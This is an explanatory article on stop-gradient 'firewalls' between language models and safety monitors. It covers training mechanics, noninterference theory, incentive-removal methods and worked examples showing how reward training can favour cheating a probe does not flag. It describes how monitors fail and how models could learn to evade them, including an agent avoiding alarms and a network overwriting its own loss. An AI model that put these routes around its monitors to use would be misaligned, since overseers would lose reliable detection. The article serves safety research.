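# Gradient firewalls between an AI model and its safety monitor: what they block and what they guarantee

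## Models, monitors and the barrier between them

A gradient firewall is a rule in an AI system's training code that stops one part of the system from altering another through the usual mechanism of learning. In AI safety, the two parts are a model, which does useful work such as writing text or code, and a monitor, which reads the model's text or internal state and scores it for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or inventing facts. Developers want the monitor to measure the model, but they usually do not want training to adapt the model to the monitor, because the model can learn to score well without behaving well. A firewall is one way to try to prevent this adaptation, and its effectiveness depends on how training works.

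### How a model learns

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. The computation runs through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. The model computes new activations for each text, using weights that change only in training.

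Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong an output was. In next-token prediction, the loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that show how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training code moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats this with the next batch of text, many thousands of times.

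To compute billions of slopes at once, the software records each arithmetic operation, and which results fed into which, in a computation graph. Backpropagation works through this graph from the loss back to the weights, multiplying the local slopes along each path (the chain rule of calculus) and adding the results where paths meet. Every gradient firewall relies on the fact that a weight receives a gradient from a loss only if some path in the graph connects them.

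After training a model on a very large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, where there is no correct text to copy. The model produces several outputs, some procedure assigns each one a number called the reward, and an update called a policy gradient makes each output more or less likely in proportion to its reward. No gradient has to pass through the procedure, so it can be a software test or a human rater. For the same reason, a reward computed from a monitor can influence a model without any path through the computation graph.

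Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. That text is the chain of thought, and a monitor can be a second language model that reads it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, put the attraction and the worry into their subtitle: "A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety". Other monitors read activations. The simplest of these is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A linear probe takes the activations h at one layer, multiplies each by a weight of its own, adds a constant and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

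p = σ(w·h + b)

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, which can take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. They trained probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an already trained image-recognition network, to predict which object a picture showed. The probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. The network's weights were final before any probe was trained, so the probes could not have caused this pattern.

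### The stop-gradient

When the monitor and model train at the same time, however, the gradient of the monitor's loss can reach the model's weights through the activations. *LION-DG* (2026), a paper on networks with extra classifiers attached, expresses this gradient as a product of three factors: the error signal at the classifier's output, the classifier's own weights, and the sensitivity of the activations to the weights of the network below. If the classifier's weights are all zero, the gradient is zero too, but normally only until the classifier's first update. A stop-gradient is more durable because it adds a fourth factor that is always zero.

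A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when the software computes gradients. *CogniEdit* (2025), a paper on image editing, writes this as y = sg(f(x)), with ∂y/∂x = 0. In an example from the documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, x² has a value of 9 and a slope of 6 at x = 3. With a stop-gradient around the x, the value is still 9 but the slope is 0. The equivalent in PyTorch, another widely used library, is `detach`. The package autoray works with both libraries and maps its own stop-gradient onto either one.

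With a monitor that reads activations, the operation sits between the activations and the monitor:

```
h, output = model(text)               # h: activations at one layer
score = monitor(stop_gradient(h))     # value passes, gradient does not
loss = task_loss(output) + monitor_loss(score, label)
update all weights against the gradient of loss
```

A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Update weights due to gradients coming from one path* had the same problem outside safety work. Two output heads shared one network, and the user wanted only one of them to train it. The solution was to detach the shared network's output before passing it to the other head.

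A toy case with two weights shows the effect of a stop-gradient. The model has one weight, θ = 2, and receives an input of 1, so its activation is h = 2. The monitor has one weight, w = 0.5, so its score is w × h = 1. If the correct score is 0 and the monitor's loss is the squared error, the loss is also 1, and its slope is 4 for w and 1 for θ. Without a barrier, training reduces both weights, so the monitor reads the activation more accurately and the activation itself shrinks, which also lowers the loss. With the stop-gradient, the score, the loss and the slope for w are unchanged, but the slope for θ is 0.

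"Gradient firewall" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. The usual technical names are stop-gradient, detach and gradient masking, the last of which covers any scheme that multiplies chosen gradients by zero. *Gradient routing*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a general scheme of this sort, implemented in practice with selectively placed stop-gradients. *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models* (2026) has a "gradient wall" that consists of a single call to `detach`. Alain and Bengio mention a way to do it without any special operation, which is to manage the probe's parameters separately from the model's so that the probe's training updates only the probe.

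Detaching a tensor blocks only gradients. According to the manual page for PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach*, the detached tensor shares its memory with the original, so overwriting one overwrites the other. A carelessly written monitor could therefore change the model's activations directly, even when the gradient is properly blocked.

### Two directions of influence

Here, "capability network" means the weights that produce the model's useful behaviour, as opposed to the monitor's own weights. The monitor can influence the capability network, and the capability objective can influence the monitor. People fear these two kinds of influence for different reasons.

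*Shaping* is any change in what the capability network learns that is due to the monitor. Suppose a model sometimes lies to users, a probe detects the lies fairly well, and the developers add the probe's score to the model's loss as a penalty. Training can then lower the loss either by making the model lie less or by changing how it encodes a lie so that the probe no longer detects it, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the two. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two well-known statements of this worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called training on such signals "The Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025. Byrnes defends a narrow exception but agrees with both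 about language models trained in the straightforward way.

Engineers sometimes produce this effect on purpose, which is good evidence that the mechanism is real. *Leveraging Gradient Reversal Loss and Multitask Learning for Datasets-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) attaches an auxiliary classifier to a network that processes recordings. The classifier learns to recognise which dataset a recording came from, but its gradient changes sign before reaching the network, so the network learns to make that recognition difficult. The purpose is harmless, since a detector of fake speech should not depend on the quirks of one dataset. But if the classifier were trained to recognise deception instead, the same code would train a model to remove the traces its monitor relies on.

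The damage can also be unintentional. *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks* concerns a network that compresses what it observes into a small set of discrete symbols. When gradients from language labels could reach the symbol layer, the diversity of the symbols fell by 7.9 percentage points, plus or minus 6.2. It fell in all three runs, so the drop looks fairly reliable, but its size is very uncertain.

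The capability objective can also damage the monitor if the same penalty is used while the monitor's weights are still trainable. The easiest way to lower the penalty may then be to alter the monitor until it outputs "safe" for every text. The developers would see the alarms disappear but would no longer have a working monitor. A stop-gradient on the activations does not prevent this. In the toy case, if the penalty is the score itself, w × h, then its slope with respect to w is 2 with or without the barrier on h, and training pushes w down. To prevent this, the code has to treat the monitor's weights as constants in the model's loss. A description of the code therefore needs to specify which value the stop-gradient wraps.

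A capability objective can also spoil a monitor indirectly, by changing the activations the monitor depends on or weights that the two share. The closest experimental analogue comes from computer vision. *FoAViS* (2026) describes a system in which a policy chooses where in an image to look next. The policy shares a backbone and a memory with the part that does the visual task, and by default a stop-gradient keeps the policy's gradient out of both. When the stop-gradient was removed and training was otherwise the same, task performance dropped. The paper checks whether the drop could be due to worse choices of where to look, the clipping of large gradients or the internal state of the optimizer (the routine that updates the weights). It finds each unlikely, so the policy gradient itself is the most likely cause. The result shows that one objective's gradient can degrade features that another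 part of the system needs, but no safety monitor was involved, and whether it carries over to a language model with a probe is an open question.

### A monitor and a model trained together

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes with and without a barrier between the probe and the model's computation, and measured what changed. This comparison makes the paper one of the more useful sources on what happens to a language model when there is no barrier.

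The researchers targeted a common kind of hallucination, in which a model makes up names, dates, citations and similar details. They had language models write long, fact-heavy answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet check each detail with web search and label it as supported or not. The labels are usable but noisy. In a test with planted errors, the procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details. The researchers used these labels to train a linear probe that reads the activations at about 95% of the model's depth and scores each token as the model produces it.

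The second version also had low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights inserted into the layers before the probe. The probe's loss trained both the adapters and the probe, while the model's original weights stayed fixed. The computation that feeds the probe also produces the text, so an adapter that makes fabrications easier to detect will generally change what the model writes.

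To limit this, Obeso and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × regularisation loss

They tried two kinds of regularisation: the ordinary next-token prediction loss, and the KL divergence between the adapted model and a frozen copy of the original. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when the two models give identical predictions. λ sets the weight of the second term.

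The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Detection is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated detail scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one (random guessing gives 0.5). The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 rated the adapted model's answers above the original's. MMLU is a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

| Set-up | Detection (AUC) | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU |
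|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0.8535 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no regularisation | 0.8938 | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.8938 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapters, next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.8880 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% |
| Adapters, KL, λ = 0.5 | 0.8898 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

Training on the probe's loss alone raised detection by four points, but the model lost 7.5 points on MMLU and lost most of its comparisons with the original. Adding the KL term at half weight kept about nine-tenths of the gain in detection, and these measures no longer showed any harm to the model. The 52.8% win rate is barely above parity, given a 90% interval of about two points either way. Increasing the weight of the next-token loss did not reliably bring the model closer to the original. Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL term for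 practical use.

They also report that some adapted models became more cautious in their claims, although nobody had trained them to. When asked for the name of a referee, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave a wrong one. The adapted model also gave a wrong answer, but added that it could not confirm it. Another adapted model cited studies on collagen and arthritis, then said in its reference list that it could not find them. The evidence is a handful of anecdotes, not a measured rate, and the change appeared only with very light regularisation and with the probe on the model's last layer. The main experiments placed the probe elsewhere. The paper's claim is therefore much weaker than that of a commenter under Byrnes's post, who cites the finding as a plain fact about joint training.

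Still, the anecdote is suggestive, because the probe's loss has no term that rewards cautious writing. One possible explanation is that the adapters made "this is invented" a more prominent feature of the activations just before the output, where it could influence the model's choice of words. The last-layer condition is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

If the effect is real, it is a welcome kind of shaping. Safety researchers fear *harmful shaping*, which improves the monitor's scores without reducing the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect, or adds such behaviour. Obeso and colleagues' set-up gave little reason to expect that, because their loss rewarded the adapters for making fabrications easier to detect, whereas a penalty on the probe's score would have rewarded making them harder to detect. The damage they found was a loss of general quality. A stop-gradient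 in front of the probe would have prevented that damage, but also the extra detection and the caution, leaving them with the results in the first row of the table.

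## What a blocked gradient guarantees, and what safety would require

A stop-gradient in front of a probe gives an exact but narrow guarantee: when the software works out how to change the weights, it sends nothing back through that point. Developers usually hope for much more, and the phrase "the monitor is isolated" can stand for any of five claims:

1. Blocked edges: the gradient is zero along every edge of the computation graph that the code marks.
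2. A clean update: in one training step, the gradient of the monitor's loss with respect to the capability network's weights is zero, counting every path between them.
3. Noninterference: training would end with the same capability network whichever monitor the developers had attached.
4. No incentive: the system cannot do better at its own objective by influencing the monitor.
5. Safe behaviour: the model, the monitor and whatever people or programs do after an alarm together avoid the harm that worries the developers.

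The list runs roughly from what is easiest to check to what matters most, but it is not a strict chain of implications. For instance, a system can have no incentive to influence its monitor even though the monitor influenced its training.

### How each claim can hold while the next fails

Suppose a monitor reads two layers of a model and the developer detaches only the first. The model has a single weight, θ = 2, and an input of 1. Its first activation is θ, or 2, and its second is 3θ, or 6. The monitor's score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6. If the correct score is 0, the squared error is 2.56. No gradient returns through the detached layer, but the second layer contributes a gradient of 2 × 1.6 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.96, so training on the monitor's error still changes θ.

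Gradient clipping can break noninterference even when the update is clean. Many training programs treat all the gradients as one vector and scale it down if its length exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the task loss has a slope of 3 for a capability weight. The monitor's loss has a slope of 4 for the monitor's own weight and, because of a stop-gradient, 0 for the capability weight. The vector's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the program divides everything by 5 and the capability slope becomes 0.6. With a different monitor that already fits its labels and has a slope of 0, the length would be 3 and the capability slope would become 1. The two monitors therefore produce different capability networks, although neither monitor's loss sends a gradient into them. Clipping the gradients for the two sets of weights separately removes this influence.

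Noninterference can hold even when a model has an incentive to avoid its monitor's alarms. Suppose developers train a coding agent without a monitor and attach one only when customers start to use it, so no monitor could have affected the training. If an alarm halts the agent's task, the agent can finish only by keeping the monitor's score low, and an agent that plans ahead can do better by avoiding alarms. That incentive exists whether or not a given model would work this out, which is an empirical question.

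Finally, suppose the monitor only writes its scores to a log, and the scores never affect what happens to the agent. The agent then gains nothing by influencing the monitor, but it can still delete a customer's files.

A stop-gradient sets the gradient of the monitor's loss with respect to the model's weights to zero in the update, but the loss still depends on those weights. In the earlier toy case with two weights, a small rise in θ raises the monitor's loss even with the stop-gradient in place, because the model's activations still determine what the monitor reports.

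### The argument from firewall to safety

Anyone who concludes from a gradient firewall that a system is safe needs something like the following premises:

1. The gradients along the marked edges are zero.
2. The marked edges cut every path from the monitor's loss to the capability network.
3. Gradients are the only route by which the monitor can influence the capability network.
4. The barrier lasts through all later training.
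5. If the monitor has no influence on the capability network, the combined system is safe.

The argument is valid, so its soundness depends on whether the premises are true. The first two premises imply a clean update at every step. Adding the premise about routes gives noninterference for one training run, and adding the premise about later training extends this to the model's whole lifetime. The last premise is that noninterference implies safety, which leaves out incentives.

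By itself, a stop-gradient makes only the first premise true. An engineer can check, with some effort, whether the marked edges cut every path, since that depends on the program. Whether gradients are the only route depends on the whole training process, including who chooses the data and what earns a reward. The clipping example shows that other routes can exist even in an otherwise careful program.

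### Noninterference as a standard

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the idea of noninterference in computer security. Earlier work had mostly described security through access control, which sets rules about who may read or write which file. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) points out that such rules describe a mechanism, so they give no guidance where the mechanism is inadequate, and a perverse system can follow them literally while being plainly insecure. Noninterference states the goal and leaves the mechanism open. A gradient firewall is a kind of access-control mechanism, so it needs to be judged against a separate standard.

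Rushby models a computer as a machine with states, actions and outputs, in which each action belongs to some user or component, called a domain. To find out whether one domain interferes with another, take any sequence of actions, delete ("purge") all those of the first domain, and run both versions from the same starting state. The first domain does not interfere if the second gets identical outputs in both cases:

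output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), a)

Here s₀ is the starting state, α is the full sequence of actions and a is a further action that the second domain uses to observe the result. The equation must hold for every α and every a. In training, the state is everything the program stores, the first domain is the monitor and the second is the capability network. If deleting the monitor's steps never changes the trained model, then any two monitors lead to the same model.

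Nobody can check every sequence of steps, so Goguen and Meseguer, and later Rushby, looked for conditions on single steps that guarantee the property for the whole run. The result is the unwinding theorem. Two states are alike if they agree on everything the capability network's side can observe. Rushby's version has three conditions. Output consistency means that alike states give the same outputs. Local respect means that the states before and after a monitor step are alike. Step consistency means that alike states stay alike after the same step. The proof compares the full and purged versions of the run one step at a time. They start out alike. Local respect keeps them alike when the full version has a monitor step that the purged version lacks, and step consistency keeps them alike when both take the same step. Output consistency then makes their outputs equal at the end.

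A stop-gradient helps with local respect, since the monitor's training no longer writes to the capability weights. It doesn't help with step consistency, which shared clipping breaks. Two states can have the same capability weights but different monitor gradients, and the next joint update then gives them different capability weights. The theorem also shows that the capability network's side of the state, which an engineer would have to keep separate, includes anything that can later change its weights, such as the optimizer's running averages, the queue of training data and the random number generator.

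Ryan (2001), in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, notes that the original definition of noninterference covers only deterministic systems. That excludes most large training runs. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) offers a version for machine learning that compares probabilities instead, to keep documents that a user may not read from affecting the answers that user gets. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) also adapts noninterference to trained models. Applied to monitors, the probabilistic version would require that the choice of monitor not change the probability of any possible trained model. This is often the more sensible test. For example, if a monitor draws its starting weights from the same random number generator that shuffles the data, swapping monitors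 changes the order of the data and so the final weights, but it need not make any kind of model more likely.

Ryan also observes that noninterference is not a property of any single run, because it asserts that if one history is possible, a related one must be possible too. No training log, however detailed, can therefore establish it without a comparison between runs or an analysis of the program. The definition can also be too strict. Ryan's standard example is an encrypted message, which changes whenever the secret text changes, even though an outsider learns nothing from it if the encryption is good. Some differences that a monitor makes to a model will be just as harmless but will still violate noninterference.

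Developers may not want complete noninterference. If a monitor finds that a model invents citations, they will probably want to fix the training data. Rushby's report deals mainly with policies that let one domain influence another only through named channels. In its example, an encryption controller must send the body of a message through the encryption device and the header through a bypass, and no other route is allowed. A policy for a monitor could likewise allow influence through a human review and forbid every other route. Rushby adds that specifying what the permitted channels must do is a separate problem. For a monitor, that problem is probably the harder one, since a reviewer who removes every flagged example from the training data lets through much of the influence the barrier was meant to block.

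### Removing an incentive and removing an influence

Noninterference concerns the monitor's effect on the capability network, not the system's incentive to influence its monitor. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) work out what it takes to remove such an incentive. They divide an agent's environment into robust state and *delicate* state. Delicate state, such as a person's political beliefs, is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easily damaged by deliberate action). A monitor fits this definition well, because computing a reward for the monitor reading the model correctly would require a better monitor.

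They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's action and its reward. In a simplified form, their proposal changes the diagram like this:

```
ordinary objective:
    action → robust state   → reward
    action → delicate state → reward

path-specific objective:
    action         → robust state   → reward
    default action → delicate state → reward
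```

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could get a different expected reward by setting that variable separately from its other effects. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the action through the variable to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the arrows into the delicate state from the agent's action and from the robust state, which removes every such path and so removes the incentive to control the delicate state. To do this, they score each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have under some default action. The designers have to supply this default by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing the state at its current value.

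Several other proposals have the same form. *Human Control* (2023) treats "causal indifference" to a shutdown instruction as a special case. A causally indifferent agent prepares for worlds with and without the instruction but plans as if its actions could not change the instruction's probability. *MONA* (2025) applies the same test of arrows to a method that trains each action only on the rewards of its own step, including an overseer's approval. The MONA agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one on all of them. The MONA agent still has a control incentive on the current step's approval, so if a monitor supplied that approval, the agent would have a reason to influence the monitor's current score.

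A small example from Farquhar and colleagues shows what the method achieves. An agent can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective, which assumes that the person stays put, takes the long path. When the researchers made 10% of this agent's actions random, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short path.

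They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. It looks less reassuring for a monitor, because an agent with no incentive to disable its monitor may still take full advantage of one that has failed for some other reason.

Removing the incentive also does not stop the agent from changing the delicate state as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and call a state *stable* if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Their second experiment shows an unstable one. In a simulation borrowed from earlier work, recommender systems choose articles for ten types of user, and users grow more interested in the topics they see. The researchers treated users' preferences as the delicate state. All three versions of their method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy. But some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some.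 An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it shifts their preferences even when it has no incentive to do so.

This simulation has none of the internal structure of a language model, but the mechanism applies directly to monitors. Suppose confident wording pleases users and also happens to lower a hallucination monitor's score. Training on user approval alone will then push the score down, even though the model has no incentive to fool the monitor and receives no gradient from it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that stability may be a fair assumption for systems that designers can isolate, though they admit that it seems hard to prove. The assumption is somewhat plausible for a monitor that reads finished text on a separate machine. It is less plausible for a probe, because ordinary training constantly changes the activations it reads.

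*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) does not assume that side effects are milder than deliberate influence, and it uses a broader definition that counts both as incentives. The broader definition is more useful to a developer who cares only whether the monitor still works, while the narrower one is better for finding the cause.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raise the deeper objection that cutting the arrow may not remove the incentive it was meant to remove. In their example, an AI that aims to sell weapons picks opponents for a player of a mobile game. It can choose an opponent who wins with an ordinary sword or one who wins with a flashy, expensive mace that is no better. Losing to the mace makes the player overrate maces, but also teaches the player how to use one. To remove the incentive to distort the player's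 opinion, the designers have the AI predict sales as if that opinion had never changed.

But opinion and skill always change together in the data. No player in it has learned to use a mace but kept the old opinion, so the AI has to extrapolate what such a player would buy. It could fit the data by predicting that skill with a mace leads to buying one. An AI that predicts this way keeps pushing the mace exactly as before, even though the diagram shows no incentive to change anyone's opinion.

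One of the researchers behind the incentive concept agreed that an agent with no control incentive over a variable may still affect it as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Armstrong's view seems stronger, since the effect on the player who bought the mace is the same whether or not people call it a side effect.

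Farquhar and colleagues mention a related limit of their method. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method requires, so designers must rely on simulation or further assumptions. A stop-gradient avoids this difficulty inside the training program, where software records every dependency, but it does not help with the world in which people use the model.

### Optimising along some paths only

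A stop-gradient and a path-specific objective both make an optimiser ignore a path that exists. Abram Demski's forum post *Partial Agency* (2019) names this pattern and discusses how far it can be trusted. Demski calls the ideas "very rough intuitions", and they are best read that way.

Write a system's loss as f(θ, θ), where the weights matter in two ways. The first slot stands for a legitimate channel, such as the quality of an answer, and the second for an illegitimate one, such as the answer's effect on later questions. The full slope is the sum of the slopes through both slots:

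df/dθ = ∂₁f + ∂₂f

Partial agency means following only ∂₁f, the gradient of the loss f with respect to its first argument. The loss still depends on the second argument, so training may settle at a fixed point where the loss is not the lowest available.

Demski argues that ordinary prediction already works like this. Suppose a network could give a slightly worse answer today, raising its loss by 0.1, to make tomorrow's question easier and lower its loss then by 1. Its total loss over the two days would fall by 0.9. But training on today's answer penalises the manipulation by 0.1, and the lower loss tomorrow strengthens whichever parts of the network produce tomorrow's answer, which need not be the parts that manipulated. Parts that benefit from the easier question without taking the penalty do better, so the manipulation tends to die out. Reinforcement learning is different because it explicitly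 credits actions for later rewards.

This is mildly encouraging for gradient firewalls. If learning optimizes only through the paths it assigns credit to, a model trained behind a barrier has no general tendency to discover and exploit the blocked path. But Demski cautions that a selection process that doesn't reward using a channel can still produce agents that care about it. The barrier limits what training rewards, and a trained system may have learned aims of its own.

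The discussion under the post is mostly about this point. Wei Dai describes a network whose goal has become lowering the number stored in memory as its loss. For a long time the best way to do that is to answer well, but a sufficiently capable network might instead find an output that exploits a flaw in the computer and overwrites the number. Another participant finds this unlikely, because such a goal requires a complex model of the machine and training tends to find simpler goals. A third objection is that partial agency may itself be more complicated to learn. Demski largely accepts this and replies that if training penalises manipulation, manipulators should lose in the long run even if they are common at the start. That reply describes the limit of training, which real training does not reach.

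The objection that matters most for monitors is that a model that can reason can work out which channels training ignored, and has grounds to use them if it is trying to achieve something in the world. Demski answers that incentives for partial agency work only if "the rules of the game remain intact". For a monitored system, those rules include the model not knowing about the monitor, or not being able to act on what it knows, and a stop-gradient enforces neither condition.

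*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes instrumental control incentives from intention. An instrumental control incentive exists if the best possible policy would benefit from controlling a variable, while intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. A diagram of the training objective can rule out an incentive under that objective, but it can't show a trained network's reasons for acting if the network has learned to pursue something else.

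### Whether isolation is enough

Even if every premise before the last is true and the system has no incentive to influence its monitor, the monitor can still be wrong. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on an unchanged model was fully isolated, but it wrongly scored the supported detail above the fabricated one in about 15% of pairs.

Errors of this size matter more when the dangerous behaviour is rare. If 100 of a million outputs are dangerous, an isolated monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones will miss 20 dangerous outputs and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so reviewers may well stop reading them.

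The capability network can also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the monitor. If a model learned to write working malware from its training text, a perfectly isolated lie detector does not remove that ability, and it raises no alarm when the model honestly answers a request for malware. Noninterference guarantees that the monitor cannot change the capability network, so the monitor cannot make the network safer or more dangerous.

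Absence of influence is therefore not enough for safety. To draw a conclusion about safety, developers also need to know how often the monitor misses the behaviour, which harms it covers and what happens after an alarm. Isolation makes the measured miss rate easier to trust. If a monitor missed 20% of dangerous outputs before further training, and nothing in that training rewarded the model for reaching the monitor's blind spots, that figure is more likely to still be roughly right afterwards. It may still have changed as the activations changed, so developers have to measure it again.

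## Rewards carry the monitor's influence without a gradient

Developers usually put a monitor's score into a reward because they want the model to misbehave less. A reward needs no path through the computation graph, so a firewall blocks only part of the monitor's influence.

### Two terms in the gradient

Let τ be one complete output, π(τ) the probability that the model produces it with weights θ, and R(τ, θ) its reward. The reward depends on θ if it includes the score of a probe that reads the model's own activations, because the same text produces different activations when the weights change. Training tries to raise the expected reward:

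J = Σ π(τ) R(τ, θ)

Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J = Σ ∇π(τ) R(τ, θ) + Σ π(τ) ∇R(τ, θ)

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, both sums are averages over the model's own outputs, which a training program can estimate by sampling:

∇J = E[R ∇log π] + E[∇R]

The first term is the policy gradient, which treats each output's score as fixed and puts only *indirect* pressure on the monitor, through the choice of outputs. The second term puts *direct* pressure on the monitor by holding the outputs fixed and changing the activations so that the same text gets a better score. A stop-gradient on the score sets ∇R to zero but leaves R unchanged, so a firewall removes only the second term. Standard reinforcement learning code already omits that term because it treats rewards as plain numbers.

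*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) writes out the same two terms for a penalty based on a probe. It adds that detaching the score does not freeze the activations the probe reads. They change as the weights change at every step, so the score of a given text can drift.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ = 0, and cheats with probability σ(θ) = 0.5. An honest answer earns 0.6, and a cheat earns 1 minus the probe's score. That score is 0.3 − 0.5θ, because θ also affects the activations the probe reads. The first term of the gradient, from changing how often the model cheats, is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.025. The second, from changing the probe's score, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Without a firewall, about nine-tenths of the gradient comes from lowering the probe's score through the activations.

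With a firewall, only the 0.025 remains, but it still pushes θ up. After a step of size 4, θ is 0.1 and the probe's score for a cheat has fallen from 0.30 to 0.25, although no gradient passed through the probe. Cheating now earns 0.75, so the next slope rises to about 0.037. If the score had been 0.3 + 0.5θ instead, the step would have been the same, because the first term doesn't depend on which way the score will move. But that step would have made cheating easier to detect, and training would have settled at θ = 0.2, where cheating and honesty earn the same reward.

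Developers can stop this drift by running the current model's text through a frozen copy of the model and having the probe read the copy. The reward then depends only on the text, so a given text gets the same score throughout training. The second term is zero even without a stop-gradient, but the first term remains.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a model can give three answers to a task, each with probability 1/3, and the reward is the task score minus the monitor's score. The model stores one adjustable number per answer and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. The slope of the expected reward with respect to an answer's number is π(R − mean R), where π is the answer's probability and R is its reward. Training therefore raises the number if the answer's reward is above the current average.

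| Answer | Task score | Monitor score | Reward | Update | Update if the honest task score is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.022 | +0.111 |
| Flagged cheat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.144 | −0.189 |
| Unflagged cheat | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.122 | +0.078 |

The monitor helps somewhat in the first case. Without it, the honest answer's update would be −0.089 and each cheat's +0.044. With it, the honest answer's update is slightly positive, but the unflagged cheat's is more than five times as large. The honest answer's update turns negative once the flagged cheat has almost disappeared, because the mean reward then exceeds the honest answer's reward of 0.6. If the other two answers are equally likely at that point, the mean is 0.75 and the updates are −0.075 for the honest answer and +0.075 for the unflagged cheat. Training would end with a model that cheats almost every time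 and has a monitor score of about 0.1.

When honest work can earn the full task score, it has the highest reward and eventually becomes the dominant behavior. The unflagged cheat still becomes more common at first because its reward is also above average, so a developer who looked only at early training might draw the wrong conclusion.

An answer with probability zero gets no update, however high its reward, because π multiplies the whole expression. If the model never produces the unflagged cheat and splits its answers evenly between the other two, the updates are +0.125 for honesty, −0.125 for the flagged cheat and 0 for the unflagged one. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but training can only reinforce answers that the model samples. If an answer has a probability of one in a million, the chance that it appears at least once in a run of 50,000 samples is about 5%. If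 it does appear, the update makes it a little more likely to appear again.

Some developers prefer *screening*, in which they drop flagged outputs from training instead of penalising them. In the first case, screening out the flagged cheat leaves task scores of 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.8. The update is −0.067 for the honest answer, +0.067 for the unflagged cheat and 0 for the flagged one. Screening therefore neither rewards nor discourages a caught cheat. The monitor has again influenced the model without any gradient, by determining which outputs are used in training.

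### Separating beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes proposed a design that would also block the first term, but only for some of the weights. In his February 2026 post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he starts from compassion, noting that people can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, even if they see and hear nothing. He concludes that the brain's reward system responds to activity inside its learned model of the world, much as a probe-based reward would. He argues that brains, unlike language models, keep beliefs and desires separate.

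In Byrnes's simplified picture, prediction trains the beliefs. Desires are a learned linear function that scores how good a thought or plan from the belief side is. The monitor reads the beliefs and alters the reward, but the reward trains only the desires. "The loop doesn't close," Byrnes writes, meaning that no gradient directly undermines the monitor's accuracy.

Byrnes's design splits θ into belief weights and desire weights. A stop-gradient on the score still lets E[R ∇log π] update every weight, whereas this design lets it update only the desire weights. This stronger barrier would prevent the drift in the one-weight example, where the same weight controlled both the cheating and the activations that the probe read.

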